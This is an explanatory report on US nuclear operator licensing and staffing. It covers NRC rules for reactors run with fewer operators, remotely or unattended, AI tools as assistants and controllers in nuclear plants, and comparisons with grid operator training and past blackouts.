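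By the same reasoning, the full program is much harder to justify at a microreactor. A 5-megawatt reactor has a two-hundredth of the power of the large plant and, very roughly, a two-hundredth of the radioactive material. If the worst loss shrank in proportion, from $150 billion to $750 million, the full program would have to remove an annual risk of about 1 in 70 to pay for itself. A design that dangerous shouldn't get a license. Losses might not shrink that much, since even a small release could lead governments to shut other reactors, but they would have to stay very large to justify the full program.

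### Shift work, recruitment and departures

Operators bear some of the burden. Crews usually rotate through 12-hour day and night shifts, which disrupts their sleep and family life for as long as they keep the job. The training week gives them a break from nights, but it often includes a test, and failing it can take them off shift. Operators can also lose their license, and the pay that goes with it, because of a medical problem. Trainees who drop out may return to their old jobs after a year or more of study.

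Marler and Heler (2023), in *Factors Affecting Hiring and Retaining the Nuclear Workforce*, collected staffing data from US plants for Idaho National Laboratory. Turnover among operators rose from 4.1% in 2020 to 7.0% in 2022, which was still lower than the rates for all nuclear plant employees (9.2%) and for engineers (12.8%). The figures combine licensed operators with equipment operators, so they don't show how many license holders left.

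Human resources managers responsible for about two-thirds of US reactors gave three main reasons why employees quit: the organization's leadership, better opportunities elsewhere, and work-life balance, including changes to work schedules. Extra pay for licenses and other skills was among the most common ways to keep people. These answers cover all plant employees, not just operators, and managers may not know or want to report why someone left.

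Departures are expensive because replacements take a long time to train. In the example plant, with 23 or 24 licensed people on shift, an increase in turnover from 4.1% to 7.0% means about two more departures every three years. At $875,000 per replacement, the extra departures cost about $600,000 a year, slightly more than NRC fees, examination writing and records combined. A company might therefore save more by improving its shift schedule than by reducing paperwork.

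Companies that aren't part of a large fleet have more trouble keeping people. Marler and Heler found that 10.4% of their operators left in 2022, compared with 6.4% at fleet companies. The gap was wider among training staff, at 17.3% and 7.4%. A fleet can move an instructor or an experienced supervisor from one plant to another, although operators need a new license for the new plant. A small company with one reactor doesn't have that option, so if two instructors leave in the same year, it may have to postpone a class and ask its remaining operators to work more overtime.

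## Reactors allowed to run with fewer operators, remotely or unattended

A large plant's crew would cost too much for a very small reactor, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tied the size and training of a crew to how much the plant's safety depends on people acting, not to cost. Where safety depends very little on people, the NRC now accepts fewer operators and lighter examinations. In 2026 it also proposed rules that would let some reactors run with nobody on site.

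### Twelve reactors, three operators

NuScale Power set the precedent with a plant of up to 12 small pressurized water reactors, each producing 50 megawatts of electricity, that share a pool of water and a single control room. The NRC's crew table doesn't cover more than two reactors in one control room, so NuScale had to propose its own crew and give evidence for it. The NRC accepted six licensed operators in its 2020 review of the design, and in 2021 it approved a plan for three, with no separate shift technical advisor. With 12 reactors, that is a sixteenth as many licensed operators per reactor as at a conventional one-reactor plant, which needs four.

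Running a NuScale plant with fewer operators was acceptable mainly because of the physics of the design. If a reactor loses all power, its valves move to their safe positions. Water then circulates by natural convection, and the decay heat passes through a steel containment into the pool. The company's analysis of design-basis accidents does not rely on any operator action. In a separate risk analysis, the company identified two human actions that could still matter, both ways to add water after several safety systems had failed.

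NuScale also had to show that so few people could handle the workload. It gave crews demanding scenarios in a simulator of the 12-reactor control room, with faults at some reactors while others needed routine attention. Observers checked whether the crews finished the necessary tasks in time, and crew members rated their workload and answered questions about the state of the plant. The crews met the company's criteria.

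As with the Halden experiments, a few trials can't establish a low failure rate. This matters less for NuScale than it would for a conventional plant, because the trials only had to show that a small crew could keep track of 12 reactors, not that it could prevent core damage. But nobody has tried this with real reactors, and the customer for the first planned US plant canceled the project in November 2023.

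In 2020 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety pointed out that operators could still do harm in NuScale's reactor, even though it can cool itself without them. During passive cooling, water boils in the core and leaves its boron behind. The steam condenses into nearly pure water, which can collect outside the core. If operators later restarted the pumps to bring the plant back to normal, they might push this water into the core and restart the chain reaction. NuScale changed the design to mix the water better, but recovery procedures would still have to avoid the problem.

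### Two kinds of plant under Part 53

NuScale's crew needed special approval, but Part 53, which took effect on April 29, 2026, turns similar reasoning into a general rule that any type of reactor can use. The NRC (2026) called Part 53 the first new set of regulations for initial reactor licensing since 1989.

Part 53 separates plants by how far they depend on people. At an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility," operators have to act to limit at least some accidents, and they need individual NRC licenses. To qualify as a "self-reliant-mitigation facility," a plant has to meet stricter conditions. In outline, the company must show that:

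- radiation doses stay within the limits in the accidents it analyzes, without any credited operator action;
- the safety functions come from the reactor's natural behavior, or from equipment that credible human errors couldn't disable;
- the plant has enough layers of protection without counting people as one of them.

The condition about human errors is important because operators can override automatic safety systems. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps started automatically, and then the operators cut back their flow. A plant where that mistake could still damage the core shouldn't qualify, however good its automatic systems are.

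Section 53.780 sets out the training and testing for operators at plants that depend on them. The table compares its text, from the eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program*, with Part 55 and with the NRC's 2026 proposal for operators who don't hold individual licenses.

| | Part 55 | Part 53, individually licensed | Part 57 proposal, generally licensed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First examination | The NRC approves it and conducts the operating test | The NRC approves it, then gives it or lets the company give it | The company gives it under a program that the NRC has approved |
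| Requalification | An operating test every year and a written examination every two years | A complete examination at least every 24 months | The company proposes the methods and pass criteria |
| Simulator | Normally a replica of the control room | Enough scope and fidelity to learn and demonstrate the job | A full replica is optional |
| Staying in practice | A fixed number of shifts per quarter | A company program that the NRC has approved | A company program |

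Part 53 therefore lets the NRC move from testing each candidate itself to something closer to Canada's system. The NRC still sees the graded papers and may send someone to watch.

The longer gap between tests is harder to defend. Part 55 allows almost two years between operating tests only occasionally, but Part 53 allows it every time, at plants where the safety analysis still relies on operator action.

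Part 53 is stricter in one respect. The company must promptly send the NRC a summary of every operator's requalification results, and operators who fail or miss the examination can't return to licensed duties until they pass a retake. If the NRC published totals from these summaries, outsiders could finally see how often licensed operators fail the examination.

### Operators without an individual license

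At a self-reliant-mitigation facility, generally licensed reactor operators run the controls. Their general license is a standing permission written into the regulations, so they don't apply for it and the NRC doesn't issue each of them a document. The employer trains and examines them, and the NRC oversees the program.

These operators must still monitor the plant and be able to shut down the reactor immediately from wherever they work. They also carry out their part of the emergency plan and send people to deal with faults. To protect the public, they can approve a departure from the plant's license.

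The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), which proposes Part 57, would use a similar general license. Companies would have to base training on an analysis of the job, as they do now, but wouldn't need the NRC's approval for the course. The NRC would approve the examination program and inspect how companies ran it. Each year a company would report the names of its generally licensed operators, and the NRC could suspend an individual or bar them from the work. The proposal would drop the medical examination because the NRC doesn't expect these operators to perform any safety function.

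An examination program would have to be valid, meaning it tests what the job requires, and reliable, meaning people of equal ability get similar results. A company with six operators would have far too few results to show that its examination is reliable. Owners of the same reactor model could solve this by sharing one examination and pooling their scores.

The NRC also expects that some plants may go "very long periods" without anyone having to work the reactivity controls by hand. An operator's general license would continue through such a period as long as their job might require them to work those controls by hand. This is an extreme form of Bainbridge's problem. The company would need a program to keep its operators proficient, but the proposal sets no minimum number of hours or exercises. A rule requiring every operator to carry out a simulated shutdown each quarter would cost little,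 and inspectors could easily check compliance.

### Part 57 and the empty site

The NRC published the Part 57 proposal on May 1, 2026. It covers microreactors and other reactors of similar risk, with outputs from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts. A design would have to meet limits on both radiation dose and the amount of nuclear material. Some companies wanted to replace both with a single dose limit of 1 rem at the site boundary, a fifth of the normal annual limit for a US nuclear worker.

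Part 57 calls a plant an "operator-dependent facility" if people have to act to keep the dose within the limit, and an "operator-independent facility" if they don't. Operators would need individual licenses at the first kind of plant, while general licenses would be enough at the second. The NRC would replace the crew table with a staffing plan that each company proposes and supports with an analysis of the work. The approved plan would become part of the license, so a company couldn't cut its crew later without asking.

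Companies could also propose to run a reactor remotely or autonomously, and the NRC asked for public comment on both options. Some of its other provisions cover sites with nobody present. For example, if an unstaffed plant uses uranium enriched well above the usual level, the company would have to count the material at least every six months instead of every 12.

In "load following," a reactor automatically changes its output in response to an outside signal, such as grid demand. The rules for existing plants don't allow this, because a licensed operator has to know about and consent to such changes. Part 57 would allow it if the reactor were kept safe by automatic controls, automatic protection or a qualified person who could step in immediately. An operator would then not have to approve each ordinary change in power.

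According to Power Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57*, the rule could let one licensed operator oversee a fleet of reactors. Sharing one operator position among ten 5-megawatt reactors would cut its cost from about $36 per megawatt-hour to less than $4. The workload could also be manageable. If each of the ten needs attention five times a year, for two hours each time, and the events are unrelated, an alarm has about a 1% chance of coming in while the operator is dealing with another. That would happen roughly once every two years with ten reactors and about once a week with 100.

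Those figures are illustrative and hold only if the events are unrelated. A regional storm, a failed network or a bad software update could cause alarms at every reactor at once. A staffing plan should include a test in which many reactors need help at the same time, as in NuScale's trials.

The NRC would keep several of the requirements it wrote after Three Mile Island. Every Part 57 plant would need displays showing the state of its safety functions, possible core damage and radioactive leakage. Operators would have to be able to start a manual shutdown immediately. Each company would also need a program for learning from events at other plants. The NRC expects generally licensed operators to have almost no influence on safety, but it would still let them depart from the license in an emergency because, it says, it can't predict every situation a plant might face.

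### Needing operators and being harmed by them

Part 57 defines an operator-independent plant only by whether people have to act. The definition leaves out whether they could cause an accident, and the proposal treats that risk inconsistently. The NRC would apply its human-factors requirement for control room design wherever an operator has to act or a credible error could push the dose over the limit. But it would let a company write its own drug and alcohol program if the plant needs no operator action *or* if a credible error couldn't push the dose over the limit. Read literally, either condition would be enough, so a plant where a credible error could exceed the limit might still qualify because it needs no operator action.

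The Army's SL-1 reactor in Idaho was a prototype for powering remote Arctic bases, designed to produce only 3 megawatts of heat. On January 3, 1961, three men were reassembling it after a shutdown when one of them pulled the central control rod out too far. The power surged within a fraction of a second, causing a steam explosion that killed all three. No operator could have reacted in time, but a design in which one rod couldn't start the chain reaction would have helped.

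The desert site kept the public's exposure low, so an accident like this might not exceed an exposure limit that applies at the site boundary. Such a limit is a reasonable way to decide how much protection the neighbors need, but it is a less complete guide to training the people who will refuel or repair the reactor.

The NRC answers that applicants would analyze a worst-case accident and show that its consequences are small. If that accident really is the worst, the analysis already covers operator error. The final rule could remove the doubt by requiring a plant to meet both conditions before its operators qualify for a general license.

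Executive Order 14300, the 2025 order that began this round of rule changes, set a deadline of November 23, 2026, for a final rule. Part 57 was apparently still a proposal in late October. On October 28, Hale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* that a different rule, on using data from government demonstration reactors, was the first major reactor rule change to become final under the order.

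### The September proposal for existing plants

On September 11, 2026, Hale reported another proposal, which would apply to existing plants as well as new applicants. According to the NRC's summary, it would add flexibility in licensing control room staff. In *NRC Proposed Rules* (2026), the Health Physics Society, a professional body for radiation safety, lists Part 55 among the regulations that the proposal would amend.

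The public had 30 days to comment once the proposal appeared in the Federal Register. In its February schedule, *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), the NRC expected to publish the proposal in May and the final rule on November 23. The proposal came out about four months late, so to keep the November date, the NRC would have had about six weeks at most to consider the comments. Hale's October report suggests that this rule wasn't yet final either.

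The reasoning behind Parts 53 and 57 doesn't apply to existing large reactors. Under those rules, the human requirements depend on the hazard and on how much the plant relies on people, and the NRC drops most of them when a design removes both. It keeps a few, such as manual shutdown, in case the analysis is wrong. A new rule can't change an existing large reactor's decay heat or its credited operator actions.

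There could still be good reasons to loosen licensing for the reactor's operators. The NRC might find that one form duplicates another, that an experience requirement keeps out capable people, or that a different examination predicts performance better. Companies and the NRC could test a new examination by checking whether people who pass it perform as well on a simulator as people who passed the old one. A change that only made licensing faster would need other evidence that crews would stay as capable.

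### The case for fewer people

Supporters of unattended reactors point first to how little heat a small core gives off. A reactor that supplies 5 megawatts of electricity produces about 15 megawatts of heat. Its decay heat is about 1 megawatt right after shutdown and falls to about 60 kilowatts a day later, roughly the output of 40 household space heaters. A suitable design can lose that much heat through its walls to the surrounding air or ground.

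This is a strong argument for reactors of this size, though passive cooling still depends on clear air passages and intact structures. A flood or landslide may not match what the safety analysis assumed, so somebody has to inspect the site afterward. A sensor could do some of the inspection, and a local technician without an operator's license could do more.

Cost is the other main argument. A remote town or military base might be unable to recruit or pay six operators, and its alternative may be diesel generators that pollute the air and need regular fuel deliveries. The NRC estimates that Part 57 as a whole would save the industry and the agency $3.76 billion if future savings are discounted at 7% a year, or $11.84 billion at 3%. Power Magazine reports that most of the savings would come from fewer exemption requests and quicker reviews, so the estimate is a poor measure of what smaller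 crews would save.

NRC officials also compare the risks of these reactors to those of research reactors, some of which have run on university campuses for decades. The comparison supports small crews and simple control rooms. It gives less support to general licenses, because operators of research reactors hold individual ones. At Reed College in Oregon, undergraduates earn NRC licenses and run the college's small reactor, so getting an individual license doesn't have to be as demanding as it is at a large plant. However, Reed's reactor doesn't supply electricity around the clock, and the NRC would need many more examiners if companies built hundreds of microreactors.

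### What could go wrong at an unattended reactor

A weakness of remote operation is its dependence on the connection between the operator and the reactor. If the only shutdown button works over a network, the operator can't use it when the network fails. The displays may fail at the same moment, leaving the operator without instrument readings, as happened to the crew at Fukushima Daiichi. A designer can have the reactor shut itself down after losing contact for a set time. This protects the core, but a broken antenna could then cut off heat to a town that relies on the reactor in an Arctic winter. A second connection of a different type, a local shutdown switch and backup heating would all help.

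Distance also limits what an operator can do. At Davis-Besse in 1985, people ran to the pumps and restarted them within minutes. A technician who has to fly to the site may take a day or more, longer in bad weather. Any calculation of whether there is time for a credited action should therefore include the journey. Many microreactor designs could still allow enough time, since their cooling is meant to work for days or indefinitely.

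Remote control gives attackers another way in. Part 57 would require companies to protect their computers in proportion to the consequences of an attack. That makes sense for a single reactor if its protection system is separate from the network and the reactor can't release much radiation whatever the attacker does. But if 50 reactors use the same software, one attack could shut them all down and cut power to 50 towns or bases. The consequences might look small if each site is assessed separately, so the NRC could also require companies to assess an attack on the whole fleet.

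With fewer people on site, there are also fewer to notice a problem with a colleague. The NRC warns that coworkers at a small plant may be less effective at spotting someone unfit for duty, partly because close groups discourage dissent. It suggests adding video observation by someone outside the group. A lone operator on a night shift, watching ten reactors that rarely change, might fall asleep, as operators at Peach Bottom did in the 1980s. The NRC doesn't plan to station full-time inspectors at these sites, so companies would need another check, such as alerts at random times that the operator has to answer.

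The loss of expertise is a more complicated objection. A company that runs one unattended reactor may end up with nobody who understands it well, but operators who run a fleet from a central site could get more experience than those at today's plants. Suppose each reactor starts up once every two years and six operators share the work. Each operator would handle a startup about once every 12 years if they ran one reactor, and about once every 14 months if they ran ten. Central operators would also see more real faults, although they would know less about the condition of any particular site.

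The most serious doubt concerns designs that nobody has run. Some would use gas, liquid metal or molten salt as a coolant, and the decision that a plant doesn't need operators would be based on analysis done before it had any operating history. Under Part 57, the NRC could issue an operating license within 6 to 12 months, and the NRC's *Proposed Part 57* says that sites could include population centers. Small amounts of radioactive material and a worst-case analysis limit the damage if the designers are wrong, but they don't rule out a late discovery like the one about boron in NuScale's reactors.

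The NRC could deal with much of this by requiring individually licensed operators on site at the first few reactors of each design. After several years, it could compare the plants' behavior with the analysis and check whether the crews had ever needed to step in. A company planning to build hundreds of reactors could easily afford the requirement, but it could add a lot to the price for a company that hoped to sell only three or four.

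## AI as an aid or controller in nuclear plants

Very small reactors may be able to run unattended because of their physics. AI could also change the operator's job at large plants, which still depend on people. At the end of 2026, US plants use AI mainly to search documents and monitor equipment. Software that advises crews during accidents or moves control rods is still mostly experimental.

### Documents, maintenance and training

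In August 2026 the California company Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, an AI assistant for the US nuclear fleet. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), staff can ask it plain-language questions about NRC guides and industry standards, or search past events by meaning as well as keyword. Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors, took part in a six-month pilot. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes a report in IEEE Spectrum that AI tools had been offered to nearly all 94 US reactors that year and accepted at most of them.

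Searching by meaning might have helped people find the similar event at Davis-Besse before the Three Mile Island accident, since the NRC had filed it under "valve malfunctions," but someone would still have had to look for it.

Andreas Bye of the Halden project treats this kind of search as low-risk. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) sorts uses of AI by whether they belong to the control loop, which consists of the operators and other functions that directly affect the plant in real time. Engineers outside the loop usually have time to check an answer. If a crew used the same tool for advice during an emergency, the tool would be inside the loop and need much stricter review. Atomic Canyon is developing a troubleshooting assistant that could be inside or outside the loop, depending on who uses it and when.

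Halden researchers began using an early form of machine learning in the 1990s to monitor equipment by checking signals and calibrating instruments. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026) describes models that researchers trained to tell normal operation from faults and cyberattacks at PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. Bye warns that even maintenance decisions made outside the loop can leave hidden faults for operators to deal with later.

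Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* (2026) reports that Nuclearn and GSE Solutions are also adding AI to simulators for operator training and analysis. Software that graded recorded sessions could give plant companies a cheap second assessment of every crew, if they first checked its grades against those of experienced evaluators.

### Advising operators

*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a language model connected to a test loop that imitates parts of a small reactor. The model read 31 measurements and correctly concluded that the loop was producing no power because its control rod was fully inserted, not because equipment had failed. It then recommended a startup in steps of 5%, with a 30-second pause after each. This reasoning is useful, but a routine startup is much easier than an accident in which an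 instrument gives a false reading.

Researchers have also tried language models on emergencies. *A Novel Task-Driven Method with Evolvable Interactive Agents Using Event Trees* (2025) describes a group of AI agents for emergency decisions. It uses a simplified plant simulation built with a programming library for video games, so success there would be weak evidence about a real control room. *NuHF Claw* (2026) proposes an AI agent that helps crews follow procedures. It notes that most existing agents are designed to finish tasks rather than to contain risk, and it favors tying the language model to conventional engineering models instead of letting it make decisions directly.

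### A language model takes an operator examination

In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 on the NRC's discontinued generic fundamentals examination. They used the 14 exam papers from the March sittings of 2015 to 2021 and the NRC's 80% pass mark. They chose a version that runs on a single workstation because plants often can't send their documents to an outside company.

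The researchers tried giving the model relevant passages from government handbooks. They also trained it on 3,577 other NRC questions, with explanations written by a stronger model.

| Version of the model | Correct answers | Papers passed |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 51.9% | 0 of 14 |
| With handbook passages | 64.6% at best | 0 of 14 |
| With extra training | 75.6% | 4 of 14 |
| With extra training and handbook passages | 79.8% at best | 8 of 14 |

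A candidate right at the pass mark, with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, would pass a 50-question paper about 58% of the time. Eight passes out of 14 is about what such a candidate would get by chance.

The best version answered 82.5% of the text-only questions correctly but only 68.4% of those with a diagram or graph. The extra training had greatly improved the model's answers to text questions but not to questions with figures. On one 2015 exam for boiling water reactors, the model scored 11 points below its average for that reactor type, though before the extra training it had scored close to its usual level on the same exam. Hwang and colleagues infer that their training questions covered some of that exam's topics poorly, and warn that a working assistant with such a gap would sound no less confident.

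Larger models passed medical and legal licensing examinations several years ago, so these scores are a poor guide to the best AI can do. They better reflect what a plant could run on its own computers with modest effort.

### Software that moves control rods

*Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes a small language model trained to change the power of a simulated pressurized water reactor. Given a starting power and a target, the model produced six numbers that set the position, timing and speed of two groups of control rods. A physics simulator carried out the command, and the researchers compared the final power with the target.

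With 1,000 training examples, the model got within 1% of the target in 6% of runs. With 100,000 examples, it did so in 92% of runs and got within 5% in 97.4%. No run missed by more than 10%. A version that skipped the first stage of training, in which the model learned what valid rod commands look like, almost never succeeded. The first stage was therefore necessary, but this comparison doesn't show whether the model is better than an ordinary controller or a licensed operator.

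The 2,000 test runs were also fairly easy, since each began from the same rod positions, needed a single command and had no faulty sensors. Even so, about 50 runs missed the target by more than 5%. Lee and colleagues describe the model as a possible component of a larger system of checks, not a safety system by itself.

In two October 2026 studies of load following, a fast learned controller imitates a slower one that repeatedly calculates the best next action. *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (2026) stresses that any such controller must stay strictly within the reactor core's safety limits. In *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (2026), the controller calculates how much boron or clean water to add, and the simulation assumes a human operator adds it.

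AI has also adjusted the power of a real reactor. In July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory announced in *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) that software had controlled PUR-1's power from Idaho, first with a conventional control loop and then with a model trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Nobody at the reactor moved a control rod by hand. According to Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026), the task was to reduce small fluctuations and keep the reactor steady.

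The software could move only an auxiliary rod, which has a small effect on the chain reaction. PUR-1's own control system sends measurements out through a one-way link, so the outside software can't send commands back to it or disable a scram. These limits were sensible for an experiment, but they also make the result little evidence of whether AI could run a plant, since ordinary control loops already hold much larger reactors steady.

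### The regulators' position

When the NRC published its strategic plan for AI in 2023, it expected the companies it regulates to use more AI. The plan has a five-level scale of autonomy. The examples below are approximate matches to those levels, not the NRC's own classifications.

| Level | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no AI | People, or conventional automation | A printed procedure |
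| 1: insight | A person, with help from a machine | NIVA |
| 2: collaboration | A person, who checks a machine's recommendation | The test loop's adviser |
| 3: operation | A machine, supervised by a person | The PUR-1 experiment |
| 4: full autonomy | A machine, without human intervention | None of the systems above |

The difference between levels 2 and 3 depends partly on how operators behave. If they accept every recommendation within two seconds, the machine is effectively making the decisions.

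In September 2024 the NRC and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications, as non-binding considerations for developers and companies. Broadly, the principles call for more caution as an AI system becomes more autonomous and the consequences of its failure more serious. A month later the NRC published a review of its regulations and more than 500 guides, which found them generally sufficient for AI, with some gaps. Nuclear Engineering International lists several of these gaps, including the need for extra testing before AI goes into operation and periodic testing afterward. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), an NRC official said that the existing regulations were flexible enough but that verifying whether an AI's output can be explained was harder.

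Newer work with France and Germany is mainly about how regulators can use AI to analyze reports of plant events. As of November 2026, the NRC's summary of its outside work on AI listed principles, research and workshops, but no binding rule specific to AI in control rooms.

The NRC's current pages call AI "super intelligence." NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the agency changed the term because of an executive order of September 29, 2026, and that the new term refers to the same systems. A plant described as using "super intelligence" may therefore have only an improved search engine.

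### Who is manipulating the controls?

US rules allow only licensed operators and supervised trainees to manipulate a reactor's controls. Conventional software already moves control rods at large plants, but this fits the rule reasonably well because a licensed operator chooses the load and supervises a control loop whose behavior engineers have specified in advance.

The rule's wording also allows an AI adviser, as long as a licensed person moves the switch. But the rule would then guarantee only that this person has a license, not that they understood the AI's recommendation or had time to reject it.

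A controller that chose its own targets and acted on them would be harder to reconcile with the rule. Idaho National Laboratory says the PUR-1 experiment was consistent with NRC requirements because the software worked alongside the reactor's safety systems and didn't replace them. That explanation leaves open who was manipulating the controls when software in another state chose how to move a rod. This was a minor issue at PUR-1 because the rod was a small auxiliary one, but it would be a major issue if the software controlled the main rods of a power reactor.

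The NRC could settle the matter by requiring that a licensed operator know what the software is about to do, have enough time and information to refuse, and be able to take over by hand. The boron controller could probably meet this test. The simulation assumes the turbine's schedule is known 30 minutes ahead, and boron acts slowly, so an operator could check each addition. An operator couldn't check rod movements every second. For those, the NRC would have to approve limits on the software in advance, and the operator would make sure the software stays within them instead of checking each action.

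### What advice does to the backup

An accurate AI adviser could help with the tasks crews find hardest. In the Halden experiments, for example, a false valve indicator misled every crew that saw it. Software that compared every measurement might have detected that other readings didn't match the indicator. But if the software had also relied on the indicator, it would have reinforced the crews' mistake.

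Bye asks whether operators will trust an AI when it is wrong or distrust it when it is right, and whether people who only monitor and review will still be able to intervene. He leaves both questions open, so it isn't yet clear how large either effect would be in a reactor crew.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, tested how 27 radiologists read breast scans when given suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists rated about 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were about 80% and 20%. A reactor crew has several people and written procedures, which may help it resist bad advice, but it also has less time to decide than a radiologist does.

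In an illustrative example, a crew working alone gets 10% of hard diagnoses wrong, and an AI adviser gets 2% wrong. The crew always follows good advice. If it also accepts 80% of the bad advice, the two together are wrong 1.6% of the time. That is a large improvement on the crew's 10%, even though the crew catches only a fifth of the adviser's mistakes.

Now suppose that relying on the adviser has weakened the crew's skills, so they are wrong 20% of the time without it. The adviser would still reduce errors overall unless it was unavailable in nearly half of all hard cases. This is a strong argument for using a good adviser. But a loss of power or a failed network could both cause an accident and disable the adviser, and the crew would then be twice as likely to make a mistake as a crew that had never used an adviser.

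Companies could protect the crew's skills by keeping some simulator tests free of AI and including wrong AI advice in others. When there is time, crews could also state their own diagnosis before seeing the software's. Bye suggests, as a "wild idea," mixing good and bad advice at random to keep operators alert. This would be useful on a simulator but hard to justify in a working control room.

These methods would also provide the missing measurements. A plant could randomly assign crews to train for a year with or without an AI adviser, then test every crew without the adviser on accidents that none had recently rehearsed.

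### Could an AI take the same examination?

The NRC licenses people, but a company could give an AI the same written questions and connect it to the same simulator. A strong model might well pass the written part. A weaker model tested by Hwang and colleagues came close to passing on fundamentals, although their questions did not cover emergency procedures or the plant's license limits.

The NRC could infer less from an AI passing the examination than from a person passing it. An examination covers only a sample of what an operator needs to know, and examiners assume that someone who does well on the sample will do reasonably well on the rest. Decades of experience with human candidates support this assumption. An AI can have odd gaps, such as the drop on a single paper that Hwang and colleagues found, and a short test may miss them.

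Licensing by examination also relies on candidates' mistakes being at least partly independent. When one operator misunderstands a procedure, a colleague may notice. If every US plant used the same model, it could misunderstand a procedure in the same way on every shift at every plant. The NRC already recognizes this common-cause problem in digital protection systems, and passing an examination would not solve it.

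Reliability is another difficulty. Bye notes that an AI developer may be satisfied with correct answers 94% of the time, whereas nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about three million test runs without a failure. Even if all 2,000 runs by Lee and colleagues had succeeded, they would have shown only that the failure rate was probably below 1 in 670.

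Human crews get difficult diagnoses wrong far more often than one time in a million, so it would be unfair to require that error rate of an AI that only took over the operator's decisions. The requirement makes sense if the AI also replaces the automatic protection system, or if nobody is left to correct it.

An AI could be tested far more extensively than a person, because it doesn't get tired and a company can test many copies at once. Three million one-hour scenarios would take about 340 years on one simulator running in real time, but roughly four months on 1,000 software copies of it. The results would still be only as good as the simulator. An AI trained on the Robinson plant's simulator could have learned the same error as the crews.

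An AI also can't lose its livelihood or face criminal charges for a willful violation, so the company would have to bear the responsibility that an operator's license now places partly on a person. And a software update can suddenly change an AI's behavior, so the company would need to keep the old version running until each new one had passed the same tests.

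## Whether the model transfers to industrial and economic functions run by AI

A tested crew can back up a reactor's automation partly because of how reactors behave and how the nuclear industry is organized. Power grids, payment systems and software share only some of those features, so the nuclear model would suit some much better than others.

### Eight conditions behind the reactor rules

Reactor crews have a known safe state to aim for, in which the chain reaction has stopped and something is carrying away the decay heat. A crew that doesn't know what broke can still work toward it. Examiners can also write a fair test, because everyone agrees on what counts as success. Many economic functions have no such state, and stopping them does harm that grows by the hour.

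Failures also have to develop slowly enough for people to respond, because training won't help with a failure that does most of its damage in ten seconds.

Crews need a process that engineers can simulate, including its rare failures, because they can't practice by overheating a real core. They also need controls and displays that don't depend on the automation, like the switch operators used to shut down Salem 1 when the automatic scram failed.

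Training stays valid only if the system's design is fairly stable. Reactors change so little that an operator who last rehearsed a rare fault 20 months ago will find nearly the same valves and switches today.

A reactor also needs few operators for the value it produces. At $50 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt plant sells about $400 million of electricity a year, so a $10.5 million training program costs less than 3% of its revenue. If 5,000 small sites together earned the same amount, they couldn't afford a tested crew at each one.

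Companies take the tests seriously because the NRC can order a plant to shut down, as it did at Peach Bottom. This power depends on there being a safe state, because a regulator will hesitate to stop something if stopping it would cause a disaster.

The last condition is that the automation doesn't mislead its operators. Even experienced crews often fail when an instrument gives a false reading. At a reactor, such readings are accidental, and trainers can add a known fault to the next year's scenarios.

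These conditions come from one industry, so some may help without being essential. Grid operators and airline pilots already work under similar rules in different circumstances.

### Grid operators: examined once, then trained

On August 14, 2003, a blackout hit eight US states and Ontario and left up to 50 million people without electricity, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The August 14, 2003 Blackout One Year Later*. Alarm software in an Ohio control room had failed that afternoon, and for more than an hour the operators didn't know. Power lines sagged into trees and switched off one after another. Investigators concluded that operators might have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before about 4:06 p.m. After that, the blackout spread in roughly seven minutes.

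The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, compared the August 2003 blackout with earlier ones. Its *August 14, 2003, Blackout* lists inadequate emergency training among the factors they had in common. *Electrical Blackouts*, in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that operators did not routinely train on realistic simulations.

Today's grid rules resemble the reactor rules in several ways. NERC certifies individual operators by examination, and companies must put certified people in charge of real-time operations. NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* requires companies to use a systematic approach to training, starting from a list of tasks that they review every year. When a company adds or changes a task, it has six months to verify that everyone assigned to that task can do it.

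Otherwise, the company only has to verify each person's ability to do each task "at least once," so an operator who showed in 2017 that they could cut off power to the right customers in an emergency may never have to show it again. NERC's certificates have long lasted three years. Operators normally renew them with continuing education, including some simulation, instead of another examination, and no government examiner watches them work.

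In 2010 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved a version of NERC's training standard that, as FERC described it, required emergency training for every system operator. The minimum was 32 hours a year. FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014) approved a version with no minimum number of hours. That version requires simulator training for emergencies only at organizations responsible for facilities or operating limits where a violation could cause widespread outages. A separate standard still requires annual training in restoring a grid after a blackout.

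It's hard to tell what certification has achieved, because companies also trimmed trees, improved their software and installed better sensors after 2003. In Texas, on February 15, 2021, power stations froze and the grid's frequency dropped so low that many of the remaining generators would have disconnected within nine minutes. Operators restored the frequency with four minutes and 37 seconds left by ordering power cuts to customers. They probably prevented a blackout that could have lasted weeks, but operator training couldn't get the frozen power stations running again, and many people died in unheated homes.

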